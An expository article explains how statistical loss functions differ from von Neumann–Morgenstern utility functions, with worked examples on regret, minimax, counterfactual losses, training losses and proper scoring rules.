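# Loss functions and how they differ from utility functions

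## What a loss function and a utility function are

A loss function assigns a number to a decision or prediction to measure how bad it is, given the true state of the world. By convention the number is never negative, and lower numbers are better. Statisticians use losses to compare methods of estimation, and nearly every machine-learning system is trained by a procedure that reduces one. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for the outcomes that person prefers. Economists and philosophers use it to describe how someone with consistent preferences chooses when the result is uncertain.

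Minimizing a loss function is the same as maximizing its negative, so in many calculations you can safely treat loss and utility as the same quantity with opposite signs. This leads to mistakes when someone reads a meaning into a particular value, such as zero, or concludes from a falling loss that a machine wanted it to fall.

### States, actions and outcomes

Before test results arrive, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have an infection. The *state* is whether the patient is ill or well, which the doctor does not know and cannot choose. The *action* is the doctor's choice to treat or not to treat. The state and action together produce one of four *outcomes*: ill and treated, ill and untreated, well and treated, or well and untreated.

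Statisticians usually say "decision" where economists say "action". They also tend to leave out the outcome and assign a loss directly to each pair of state and decision. In their problems the state is often a quantity, such as the share of defective items in a shipment, and the decision is an estimate of that quantity or a choice that depends on it.

### The statistician's loss

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, the statistician Abraham Wald (1950) gave the loss function its general form, which he called a "weight function". It takes a decision and the true probability distribution behind the data, and returns the loss from making that decision under that distribution, as a number that is zero or more. Wald calls a decision correct if its loss is zero and wrong if its loss is positive. Of two decisions, the one with the smaller loss is preferable.

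In Wald's example, an inspector must accept or reject a factory lot. Accepting is better while the share of defective units, $p$, is below some threshold $p_0$. The loss from accepting is zero up to the threshold and $c_1(p - p_0)$ above it. The loss from rejecting is $c_2(p_0 - p)$ below the threshold and zero above it. At least one of the two decisions therefore has zero loss for any value of $p$. With a threshold of 5%, $c_1 = 200$ and $c_2 = 100$, if 8% of the units are defective, the loss is 200 × 0.03 = 6 from accepting and 0 from rejecting. If 2% are defective, the loss is 0 from accepting and 100 × 0.03 = 3 from rejecting.

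Constants like these are not always available. Wald notes that when someone accepts or rejects a scientific hypothesis, it may be hard to put a number on a mistake. For such cases he suggests a cruder function that is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. The inspector could pick two limits, say 3% and 7%, and count acceptance as wrong only above 7% and rejection as wrong only at or below 3%. Between those limits, the loss is 0 for either decision. This function ignores the size of a mistake, so accepting a lot with 8% defectives has the same loss as accepting one with 40%.

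Current definitions of a loss function differ in what they require beyond non-negativity. Nikulin's *Loss function*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, accepts any non-negative function of state and decision. This includes even a function that equals 7 for every state and decision, which cannot help anyone choose. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Toronto, also requires the loss to be zero when the estimate is right and positive otherwise. The MIT lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003) treat zero loss for the correct decision as an optional condition. All three of Evans's standard examples meet the stricter requirement. If the true value is 10 and the estimate is 13, squared-error loss is 9, absolute-error loss is 3, and 0–1 loss, which depends only on whether the estimate is wrong, is 1.

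A loss scores one decision in one state. A method can produce different decisions from different data, so statisticians judge it by its average loss, weighting each loss by its probability. This average is called the *expected loss*, or *risk*. Wald compares two rules for deciding from nine noisy measurements whether an unknown mean is below zero. The first rule uses the average of the measurements, and the second uses their median. A wrong verdict has a loss of 1, unless the true mean is so close to zero that a mistake hardly matters. Suppose the true mean is 0.5, well outside that zone, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. Wald's formulas then give a 6.7% chance of a wrong verdict for the first rule and 11.0% for the second, so the expected losses are 0.067 and 0.110.

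Wald's "risk" also includes the expected cost of gathering the data, which here is the cost of nine measurements under either rule. *Decision Theory* leaves that cost out and uses "risk" to mean expected loss, which is now the common usage. Wald calls one rule uniformly better than another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Often neither rule is uniformly better, and the statistician then needs something more, such as probabilities for the states or the minimax policy of comparing only worst-case risks.

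### Why the floor is at zero

The convention fits the treatment of measurement errors, where the idea of a loss has its roots. An astronomer's estimate of a position can be too high, too low or exactly right, and zero is the natural score for an exactly right estimate because no estimate can be better. This works only if the score ignores the direction of an error. With signed errors, an estimate that was 3 too low would beat a perfect one, and a method that was 3 too high half the time and 3 too low the other half would average zero, the same as a perfect method.

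According to Harter's *The Method of Least Squares and Some Alternatives* (1974), Pierre-Simon Laplace looked for the best average of three observations in 1774 and proposed, as one criterion, minimizing the sum of the errors multiplied by their probabilities. His 1781 version covers any number of observations and states explicitly that the errors enter without regard to sign. In today's terms, it minimizes expected absolute error. Laplace listed three other criteria but regarded this one as fundamental. In *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, he sought the way of combining a great number of observations that minimizes the mean error "that we are able to fear", which is already close to the language of loss, and arrived at the method of least squares.

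Carl Friedrich Gauss squared errors to remove their sign. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (Sheynin, 2017) recounts that in a memoir of 1823 Gauss measured precision by the average squared error and called the result the "mean error to be feared". He thought the square was the simplest choice but granted that any other even power would have been possible. The relevant property that even powers share is that they are zero when the error is zero and positive otherwise.

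*The Method of Least Squares*, an online guide to the historical proofs, mentions the charge that Gauss begged the question by assuming that the importance of an error grows as its square. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé thought that Gauss had no real choice. According to Sheynin, Bienaymé proved in the 1850s that a key formula in Gauss's argument, which gives the error of an estimate from the errors of the separate observations, fails for every even power except the square. That is a good reason to find the square convenient, but it does not show that an error of 6 does four times the harm of an error of 3, which depends on what the estimate is for. The dispute was over the shape of the curve, whose lowest point stayed at zero.

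There is less reason to keep the floor at zero outside estimation. Evans remarks that one can think of loss as negative utility, but that statistical theory has no notion of achieving a gain. Investors, however, can gain. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Theoretic Framework* allows the loss to be any real number and gives the example of choosing among five investment programs. The first has a loss of −4 in a good economy and 4 in a bad one. The third, which resembles a risk-free bond, has a loss of −1 in both. Zero marks the investor's starting point rather than a perfect decision, since the lowest available loss is −4 in the good economy and −6 in the bad one. One can still average these losses and compare the averages as before. The floor is therefore a convention, though a well-motivated one for estimates. Measuring each program's regret, its shortfall from the best program in the same state,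 would restore the floor for the investor.

### The utility function

For the doctor, a perfect score is not the obvious starting point. Even the right treatment leaves an ill patient worse off than a healthy one, and the doctor cares about that difference as well as about having made the right call. Suppose that the doctor rates the four outcomes like this:

| | Patient ill | Patient well |
|---|---|---|
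| Treat | 60 | 95 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 100 |

Suppose also that the doctor puts the chance of illness at 10%. The expected utility of treating is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 95 = 91.5. The expected utility of not treating is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90. The doctor should treat, although the patient is probably well.

The 0 and the 100 are arbitrary labels for the worst and best outcomes, but the 60 reflects the doctor's preferences. It means that the doctor finds "ill and treated" exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The 95 means that the doctor finds that outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a 95% chance of the best outcome and a 5% chance of the worst. In principle, one could build the whole table by offering the doctor gambles and noting which gamble the doctor finds exactly as good as each outcome.

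In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a table exists. Their theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, a lottery being a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and it needs four axioms:

- The person can compare any two lotteries, ties allowed.
- The comparisons are transitive: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
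- If B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This is the continuity axiom.
- If the person prefers A to B, then mixing each of them in the same proportion with some third lottery leaves the preference as it was. This is the independence axiom.

If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The theorem also settles how much freedom remains. Another function $v$ represents the same preferences if and only if

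$$v = a\,u + b, \quad a > 0.$$

Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation: multiply by a positive number, then add any constant.

Doubling every entry in the doctor's table and subtracting 190 is such a transformation. "Ill and treated" becomes −70, "ill and untreated" −190, "well and treated" 0, and "well and untreated" 10. The expected utilities become −7 for treating and −10 for not treating, so treatment is still better. Two outcomes now have negative utilities and a third has a utility of zero, but the doctor's preferences are the same. The zero point of a utility function and the signs of its values therefore carry no information, so a negative utility does not mean suffering and a utility of zero does not mean indifference to being alive.

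The transformation does preserve the ratio between differences. Leaving an ill patient untreated scores 60 points lower than treating them, and treating a healthy patient scores 5 points lower than not treating them. This ratio is 12 to 1 in both the original and transformed tables, so in both, treatment is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 1 in 13, or about 7.7%.

Other transformations can change the recommendation even if they keep the outcomes in order. Squaring the four original numbers keeps the ranking, with 10,000 for the best outcome, then 9,025, 3,600 and 0. But the expected values are now 8,482.5 for treating and 9,000 for not treating, so the recommendation flips. Any increasing function will do for someone who only needs to know which outcome is better, but when the outcomes are uncertain, the spacing between the numbers matters too.

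The theorem holds only if a person's preferences obey the axioms, and people do not always obey them. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample. Offered 1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of 1 million or a 10% chance of 5 million, many of the same people take the 10% chance of 5 million. No utility function allows both choices, because the second pair is just the first pair with an 89% chance of 1 million removed from each option. Defenders of the axioms reply that the axioms describe how people ought to choose, and that a person who sees the conflict has reason to revise one of the answers. Even if they are right, a person whose choices break the axioms has no utility function of this kind.

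*Decision Theory* permits a utility of minus infinity for a wrong decision that leads to ruin or death. If the doctor gave "ill and untreated" that value, the doctor would have to treat even if the chance of illness were one in a billion. The continuity axiom rules out such values, because no mixture containing an infinitely bad outcome could be as good as a mediocre one.

### Training loss and reward

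Machine learning adopted the loss function from statistics and uses it to train models. A model contains adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and a training procedure adjusts them to lower a number called the *training loss*. In the simplest case, the training loss is the average loss over a set of examples. If a weather model predicts 18, 21 and 25 degrees on three days and the measured temperatures are 20, 21 and 24, the squared errors are 4, 0 and 1, and the training loss is their average, 5/3, or about 1.67. The procedure then changes the parameters slightly in a direction that should reduce this number, and repeats.

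The average loss over a finite set of examples approximates the expected loss, which is defined by the true probabilities. Designers often add terms to this average that don't measure the error of any particular prediction, such as a penalty on large parameters.

*Reward* is a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number that scores its behavior, and is trained to raise the total. A designer might give a game-playing program 1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and −0.01 for every move. As with utility, higher reward is better and negative values are normal. But a designer writes the reward down, as with a loss, without using the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

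### Four differences

People minimize a loss and maximize a utility, but that is the least of their differences. *Decision Theory* notes that the negative of any loss function is a utility function. The reverse does not hold in general, because a loss of zero means, on Evans's definition, that the decision was exactly right, while the zero of a utility can be set anywhere. As the same MIT notes explain, a loss measures how far off a decision was compared with the other available decisions, while a utility also reflects that some states are better to be in than others. That is why the doctor assigns 60 to a correctly treated infection but 100 to a healthy patient left alone.

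Loss functions and utility functions differ less clearly in where their numbers come from than it first seems. Wald treats the weight function as given before the analysis starts, but also describes it as an expression of preference, and *Decision Theory* holds that both losses and utilities reflect the preferences of whoever decides. The practical difference is in what could prove the numbers wrong. Evans asks whether data can refute a loss function, and answers that in general this does not seem possible. A designer declares the loss function, and others can call it a poor choice but not a false one. A utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense is a claim about a person's preferences, so it can be false. If the doctor believes that the chance of illness is 10%, understands the options, and still prefers not to treat, then the table above is not that doctor's utility function.

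A utility function summarizes an agent's preferences, so it belongs to that agent. In Nikulin's definition, a loss also belongs to someone, the experimenter who incurs it. A training loss, however, belongs to a procedure, in which the training program computes it and uses it to adjust the model's parameters. After training, an engineer can delete the code for the loss and the model will run as before. The definition of a loss function does not tell us whether a trained model has goals of its own, or whether low loss could be one of them.

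## Turning a utility into a non-negative loss, and back

The doctor's utilities run from 0 to 100, so reversing their signs would give losses between −100 and 0. Subtracting each utility from a number at least as large keeps every loss at zero or above. Two such numbers are in common use.

One way is to subtract each utility from the highest utility in the table, which is the 100 for "well and untreated". We can call the result the *ceiling loss*. The other way is to subtract each utility from the highest the doctor could have reached given the patient's actual condition, which is 60 if the patient is ill and 100 if the patient is well. The result is called *regret*.

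| | Ceiling loss, ill | Ceiling loss, well | Regret, ill | Regret, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 40 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Do not treat | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

With a 10% chance of illness, the expected ceiling loss is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 for treating and 10 for not treating. The expected regret is 4.5 for treating and 6 for not treating. Treating is better by 1.5 points on both measures, as it was on the original utilities (91.5 against 90).

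### Why the ranking survives

Write $u(a,s)$ for the utility of action $a$ in state $s$, $p(s)$ for the probability of the state, $M$ for the highest utility in the whole table and $m(s)$ for the highest utility in state $s$. Then the expected ceiling loss of an action is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,[M - u(a,s)] = M - EU(a),$$

where $EU(a)$ is the action's expected utility, and its expected regret is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,[m(s) - u(a,s)] = \sum_s p(s)\,m(s) - EU(a).$$

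Each expression is a constant minus expected utility. For the doctor the constants are 100 and 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 100 = 96. As long as the constant is the same for every action, the action with the higher expected utility has the lower expected loss, by the same margin. The proof doesn't use the fact that $m(s)$ is a maximum, so any other function of the state would also preserve the ranking. Using the maximum only makes the smallest loss in each state zero.

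The 96 is the average utility the doctor would get with a perfect test, by treating the ill patients and leaving the healthy ones alone. Without the test, the best average the doctor can get is 91.5, so the test is worth at most 4.5 points, which is the expected regret of treating.

The ceiling loss can be used only if utility has a finite upper bound. Suppose a baker's utility is the number of customers who turn up, minus one for every loaf baked too many or too few. If there is no limit to how many customers might come, no finite $M$ is large enough. Regret can still be used, because when $s$ customers come, the baker's best choice is to have baked $s$ loaves, which gives a utility of $s$. The regret from baking $a$ loaves is then the absolute error, $|a - s|$. *Decision Theory* gives this state-by-state conversion on the condition that the best utility in each state is finite. Comparing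 averages also requires the average of those best utilities to be finite.

Subtracting a ceiling loss from 100 recovers the original utility. Reversing its sign also works, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. Reversing the sign of the doctor's regrets gives 0 and −5 for treating and −60 and 0 for not treating. These numbers lead to the same choice between the two actions, but they aren't a positive affine transformation of the doctor's utilities, because "ill and treated" and "well and untreated" had utilities of 60 and 100 and are now both 0. Recovering the original table requires adding 60 to the column for ill patients and 100 to the column for healthy ones, and these amounts can't be determined from the regret table alone.

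### When an action changes the odds

The proof assumes that $p(s)$ is the same for every action. This holds for the doctor, whose prescription cannot change whether the patient arrived with an infection, but not for many other decisions.

A town can either maintain its flood wall or let the wall decay and buy rescue boats. If the town stays dry, maintaining the wall has a utility of 10 and buying boats has a utility of 9. If the town floods, the utilities are 0 and 1. The town stays dry with probability 0.9 if it maintains the wall, but only 0.05 if it buys boats.

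| | Utility if dry | Utility if flooded | Chance of staying dry | Expected utility | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the wall | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| Buy boats | 9 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.05 |

The wall has far higher expected utility, but a town that minimized expected regret would buy the boats. Regret is 1 for having the wall in a flood and 1 for having boats in a dry year. A town with boats and no wall floods 95% of the time, and boats are the right equipment for a flood, so it incurs regret only 5% of the time.

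The term $\sum_s p(s)\,m(s)$ is no longer constant. It is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 for the wall but 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 for the boats, so each action is measured against a different standard, and the one for the boats is very low. The ceiling loss avoids this problem because $M$ is 10 whatever the town does. The expected ceiling loss is 1.0 for the wall and 8.6 for the boats.

Redefining the states so that the town's decision doesn't affect their probabilities fixes the problem with regret. Each state now specifies both whether the town would flood with the wall and whether it would flood with the boats, which gives four states. If the two possibilities are independent, the town would be dry with the wall and flooded with the boats in 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases. Buying boats in those cases means getting 1 when 10 was available, a regret of 9. Over all four states, the expected regret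 is 0.14 for the wall and 7.74 for the boats. The difference is 7.6, the same as the difference in expected utility.

### Worst cases

A statistician who has no probabilities for the states cannot average over them, and may turn to minimax, choosing the action whose largest loss is smallest. For the doctor this makes no difference to the decision. The largest ceiling loss is 40 for treating and 100 for not treating, the largest regrets are 5 and 60, and treating wins both times. It is not hard to find a table where the two conversions disagree:

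| | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Largest ceiling loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action *a* | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Action *b* | 1 | 2 | 99 | 98 |

Minimax on the ceiling loss leads to *b*, which gives one more point than *a* in state 1 but 98 fewer in state 2. Minimax on regret leads to *a*. The two losses differ by a term that depends only on the state. This term cancels when one compares average losses, but not when one compares maximum losses, because it helps determine which state is worst.

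The rule "minimize the worst-case loss" therefore doesn't settle a decision unless it specifies which kind of loss is meant. Wald did not separate the two kinds, according to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of how decision theory passed from statistics into economics. They coincide if the best available income in every state is zero, as in Wald's factory-lot example, where in each state one of the two decisions causes no loss. The statistician Leonard Savage separated them in a 1951 review of Wald's book. He defined loss as the most that one could have earned in the state minus what one did earn, and wrote that nobody had offered a serious justification for applying minimax to negative income. Negative income is income with its sign reversed, so it differs from the ceiling loss only by a constant.

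Savage's main complaint about applying minimax to the ceiling loss was that the decision need not depend on the observations, however many there are. He thought such a rule could not serve as a foundation for statistics. Suppose that someone offers the doctor a perfect test for the infection. Under the ceiling loss, the worst case is 40 with or without the test, from treating a patient who is ill. A doctor who applies minimax to this loss would therefore give up nothing for the test, even though it would spare every healthy patient a useless treatment. A doctor who applies minimax to regret has a worst case of 5 without the test and 0 with it, and so would give up as much as 5 points for it. If this doctor may choose by a random draw, the worst case without the test falls to about 4.6, and so does the most the doctor would give up.

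Savage (1972) says minimax has a reputation as an "ultrapessimistic" rule because people confuse loss with negative income, and mentions having heard that using the rule amounts to assuming that nature is malevolent. His defence of minimax depends on a strict definition of loss, under which, in every state, at least one action must have a loss of exactly zero.

In his 1951 review, Savage also gave a positive reason to use regret, which Giocoli sets out. Savage thought that a single person always has some opinion about how probable the states are, and so does not need minimax, but that a group may have no shared opinion. For example, a committee may be choosing between *a* and *b* when one member is convinced that state 1 holds and another is convinced that state 2 does. The first member thinks choosing *a* sacrifices one point, and the second thinks choosing *b* sacrifices 98. Regret measures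 these sacrifices, so by minimizing the largest regret the committee keeps "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" as small as possible. This is a good argument for committees whose members accept one utility scale and differ only about the facts, but it doesn't help a person who has no idea which state holds and nobody to compromise with.

Savage adopted the word "regret" half-heartedly, and the calculation does not require anyone to feel it. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, treats regret as a feeling and shows that the recommendation can then change. In his example, one action pays $10, $10 or $2 in three states, a second pays $1, $30 or $1, and a third pays $4, $18 or $7. The largest regrets are 20, 9 and 12, so minimax regret selects the second action. But if the person learns only the payment and not the state, receiving $10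 from the first action does not reveal whether the best available payment was $10 or $30. Bonanno assumes that people feel regret only when they know they could have done better. The first action's largest regret then drops from 20 to 5, and minimax regret selects that action instead. Someone who uses regret to measure decision quality should ignore this adjustment, because in the second state the first action still pays $20 less than the best one, whether or not the person finds out.

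### Dependence on the menu

Regret compares each action with the best alternative, so it can change when the list of alternatives does. Let *a* give 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, and let *b* give 6 and 5. The best available utilities are 6 and 10. The largest regret is 6 for *a* and 5 for *b*, so the choice is *b*. Now add an action *c* that gives −10 and 14. The best available utility in the second state rises to 14, and the regrets become:

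| | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| *b* | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| *c* | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The choice is now *a*. Adding *c* has reversed the choice between the other two options, even though *c* itself is not chosen. Allowing random choices makes the change smaller but doesn't remove it. The best mixture puts a weight of 5/11 on *a* before *c* is added and 9/11 afterwards, with no weight on *c*.

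This violates what economists call Sen's condition α, or Chernoff's condition, which requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen after other options are removed. Anyone who gives each option a fixed value and chooses the one with the highest value satisfies the condition.

Savage had a reply for group decisions. Once *c* is available, a committee member who is sure of the second state could get 14 points, so *b* falls 9 points short of that member's best option instead of 5. A fair compromise may well change when one member's prospects improve, even if the compromise isn't the new option. This reply works for a committee, but when one person decides alone, it is hard to see why an option that nobody will take should determine the choice between two others.

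Minimax on the ceiling loss does not depend on the menu in this way, because a new option can only raise the ceiling shared by all the actions or leave it unchanged. In the example it leads to *b* before and after *c* arrives. However, it can violate the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse the preference between them. In the earlier pair, *a* gave 0 and 100, *b* gave 1 and 2, and this rule led to *b*. If a fair coin decides whether to keep the chosen action or replace it with a third one that gives 100 and 0, the average utilities are 50 and 50 for the gamble on *a*, and 50.5 and 1 for the gamble on *b*. The gamble on *a* now has the better worst case, so the preference is reversed. Minimax regret leads to *a* before the coin is introduced and to the gamble on *a* afterward. A person without probabilities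 who has only these two rules to choose from must therefore either let irrelevant options matter or break the independence axiom.

### Whether minimax regret also wastes evidence

The doctor's test made minimax regret look much better than minimax on the ceiling loss. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, argued that Savage had not been critical enough of minimax regret, and gave an example in which the charge of ultrapessimism applies to minimax regret but not to minimax on negative income. He then studied problems in which one may gather data in stages before choosing between two final actions. In these problems, for every payoff table with at least three states, in regret form or not, there is an experiment for which the minimax rule is ultrapessimistic.

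Minimax regret can leave useful evidence unused. Suppose a patient has one of three infections. Drug A has regrets of 0, 10 and 0, and drug B has regrets of 10, 0 and 4. A laboratory offers a test that detects the third infection but cannot tell the first two apart. The worst case lies in the first two, so the largest regret is 10 with or without the test (or 5, if the doctor picks a drug by tossing a coin). Minimax regret therefore gives the test no value, but if the infections have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, the test lowers the smallest achievable expected regret from 3.6 to 2.0.

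Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, answered that the two rules are still not equally good. In some problems, no experiment has any value to someone who applies minimax to negative income, but it is always possible to design one that has value to someone who applies minimax to regret. In the example with the two drugs, a test that identified all three infections would reduce the largest regret to zero.

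Sadler also points out that people who do use probabilities decline some relevant experiments. The doctor who puts the chance of illness at 10% treats whenever that chance is above about 7.7%. A blood test that could only move the chance down to 8% or up to 20% gives information about the patient, but it cannot change the treatment, so it is worth nothing to the doctor. Declining to pay for evidence is therefore not a fault in itself. Minimax on negative income is faulty because it can make all evidence worthless even when the right action plainly depends on the facts, as it did with the doctor's perfect test.

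Minimax reasoning can even favor ignoring freely available evidence. *When Ignorance is Bliss* considers someone who knows how probable the states are but not how a further observation relates to them. Suppose the doctor knows that 10% of patients are ill and sees each patient's blood type, but doesn't know whether blood type is related to the illness. Treating everyone has an expected utility of 91.5 whatever the connection. Any policy that departs from this for some blood type will do worse under some possible connection, so ignoring blood type is the minimax choice.

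On balance, Sadler's reply holds. Savage was wrong to think regret immune to the problem, but right that it responds to evidence in cases where negative income may not. This did not save the minimax theory of statistics. Giocoli quotes Savage calling it "an acknowledged failure" in 1961, by which time Savage had turned to methods that use personal probabilities throughout.

### Losses that depend on what did not happen

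Regret is simple to compute from a table that lists what each action would have produced. Records of real decisions show only the outcome of the action taken. For example, a hospital's records show whether a patient who took a drug survived, but not whether the same patient would have survived without it.

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, ask when data can settle which decision has the lower expected loss. They call a loss standard if it depends only on the decision and the outcome that followed, and *counterfactual* if it also depends on the outcomes that other decisions would have had. Regret is the leading example of a counterfactual loss.

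Suppose that in a trial 60% of patients survive with a new drug and 50% without it. Count a regret of 1 for every patient who dies but would have lived under the other choice. Let $h$ be the share of patients who would survive only without the drug. The expected regret of giving the drug is $h$. The expected regret of withholding it is $h + 0.1$, because the share who would survive only with the drug exceeds $h$ by the 10-point difference in survival rates. The trial data don't determine $h$, which may be anything from 0 to 0.4. But the difference in expected regret is always 0.1, so the drug is the better choice. Counting deaths instead of regret would lead to the same choice.

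Suppose that a physician who takes "do no harm" seriously counts a death caused by the drug twice as heavily as a death from withholding it. The expected loss is then $2h$ for giving the drug and $h + 0.1$ for withholding it. Giving the drug is better if $h$ is below 0.1 and worse if $h$ is above it, and the trial results are consistent with either case. Adding more patients would not settle which is true, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug.

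Koch and Imai prove that the data identify differences in expected loss if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of just one possible decision, plus a term that may involve all the outcomes but does not depend on the decision taken. Ordinary regret is additive because the best available outcome is a term of that last kind, but the loss that gives harm double weight is not additive. The theorem assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they would fare, and that every treatment had some chance of being given.

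Koch and Imai show that, with two possible decisions, every additive loss has a standard loss that ranks the policies identically. The two losses differ by a term that does not depend on the decision. They add that this term leaves the best policy unchanged under expected loss and under minimax regret, but can change it under plain minimax, for the same reason that *a* and *b* differed above.

With three decisions the equivalence can fail. Their illustration is a judge who must release an arrestee, impose supervision, or order detention until trial. Put some numbers to it: a new crime has a loss of 20, supervision costs 1, and detention costs 3 and prevents all crime. The judge also adds 1 for supervising, and 5 for detaining, someone who would have committed no crime if released. Under supervision, 20% of arrestees commit a crime. Consider two groups that differ only in how many would stay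 out of trouble if released:

| Share who would commit no crime if released | Release | Supervise | Detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.0 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 8.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The best decision is detention for the first group and supervision for the second. No standard loss could produce this switch. Each decision has the same outcomes in both groups, so a loss that depends only on the outcome of the chosen decision must rank the two decisions identically in both groups. Koch and Imai describe the additional factor as the difficulty of a decision, meaning how few of the alternatives would also have turned out well.

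In the drug example with $h = 0.2$, the double weight on harm favors withholding the drug although fewer patients would then survive. Critics have argued that such preferences are irrational because they break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the axioms can all hold if an "outcome" includes what would have happened under the other decisions, but can fail if it includes only what did happen. In one of their examples of failure, three treatments each give one of three equally likely health scores: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The scores are independent, and a person prefers whichever of two treatments is more likely to give the higher score. The first treatment beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats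 the first, each with probability 5/9, so the person's preferences form a cycle.

Koch and colleagues see no contradiction here, because each comparison involves a different pair of counterfactual outcomes. This is mathematically correct, but a patient who has to pick one of the three treatments still has circular preferences among them. Knowing that these preferences are consistent on a larger space does not help the patient choose.

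### What regret leaves out

Zero regret means that no available action would have done better in that state, even if the outcome was disastrous. If a patient has an incurable illness and every treatment ends in death, every treatment has zero regret.

The same gap can mislead anyone who compares institutions by their losses. For example, two clinics might share the doctor's utilities but see different patients. During an epidemic, 90% of the first clinic's patients are ill, and it has a perfect test, so it treats all the ill patients and no one else. Its average regret is 0 and its average utility is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64. At the second clinic, 10% of patients are ill, and it has no test and treats everyone, so its average regret is 4.5 and its average utility is 91.5. The first clinic makes better decisions even though its patients are worse off, so regret is suitable for judging the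 staff but not for deciding where help is needed.

The missing information cannot be recovered from the regret table alone. If we subtract 1,000 from both of the doctor's utilities for an ill patient, infection becomes a catastrophe whether or not the doctor treats it. Yet the regrets for an ill patient are still 0 and 60, and the rest of the table is also unchanged. The ceiling losses for those two outcomes rise from 40 and 100 to 1,040 and 1,100.

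## Choosing the loss to train on

A designer can score decisions with a loss converted from a utility, but that loss isn't necessarily the right one for training a model. Training adjusts the model's predictions to reduce the loss, so the choice of loss determines which quantity the model learns to estimate.

Suppose a shop sold 1, 2 and 9 umbrellas on three days, and a model must predict the same number for every day. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, 4, which gives a total error of 9 + 4 + 25 = 38, while predicting 2 would give 1 + 0 + 49 = 50. The best prediction under absolute error is the median, 2, which gives a total of 1 + 0 + 7 = 8, while predicting 4 would give 3 + 2 + 5 = 10.

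The slopes of the two losses explain the difference. As the prediction $a$ rises, the total squared error changes at the rate $2[(a-1)+(a-2)+(a-9)]$, which is zero when $a$ is 4. The total absolute error changes at a rate equal to the number of days with sales below $a$ minus the number with sales above it, regardless of how far those sales are from $a$. That rate changes from negative to positive at the middle observation, 2. If the shop had sold 90 umbrellas on the third day instead of 9, the mean would be 31 and the median would still be 2.

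The shopkeeper may need neither number. If each unsold umbrella costs 1 and each missed sale costs 3, stocking 2 umbrellas a day costs 22 over the three days, stocking 4 costs 20, and stocking 9 costs 15. The best stock at these costs is the 75th percentile of demand, because 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Under 0–1 loss, the best prediction would be the most common value.

Most models also receive inputs, such as a weather forecast, and the same reasoning applies to each set of inputs. With enough data, a flexible enough model trained on squared error predicts close to the mean sales for each forecast, and one trained on absolute error predicts close to the median.

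### Losses for probability forecasts

A model can also report a probability for each possible outcome. A *proper scoring rule* is a loss on such reports whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected loss. (Some authors reverse the sign, so that higher scores are better.)

The two most common examples are log loss and the Brier score. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Engineers train most classifiers on its average over many cases, which is called cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

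If the true chance of rain is 0.7, these are the expected losses for four possible reports, with absolute error for comparison:

| Reported chance | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The expected Brier score and log loss are lowest at a report of 0.7, though neither is zero there, because the rain is uncertain even to someone who knows its true chance. Expected absolute error keeps falling until the report reaches 1. For a report $p$, it is $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$, so a forecaster who wants a low score should claim to be certain of rain. As in the umbrella example, absolute error is lowest at the median, which is 1 here, while the mean is 0.7.

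The Brier score is proper for any true chance $q$. Its expected value is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, and the derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, which is zero only at $p = q$. For log loss the derivative is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is also zero only at $p = q$.

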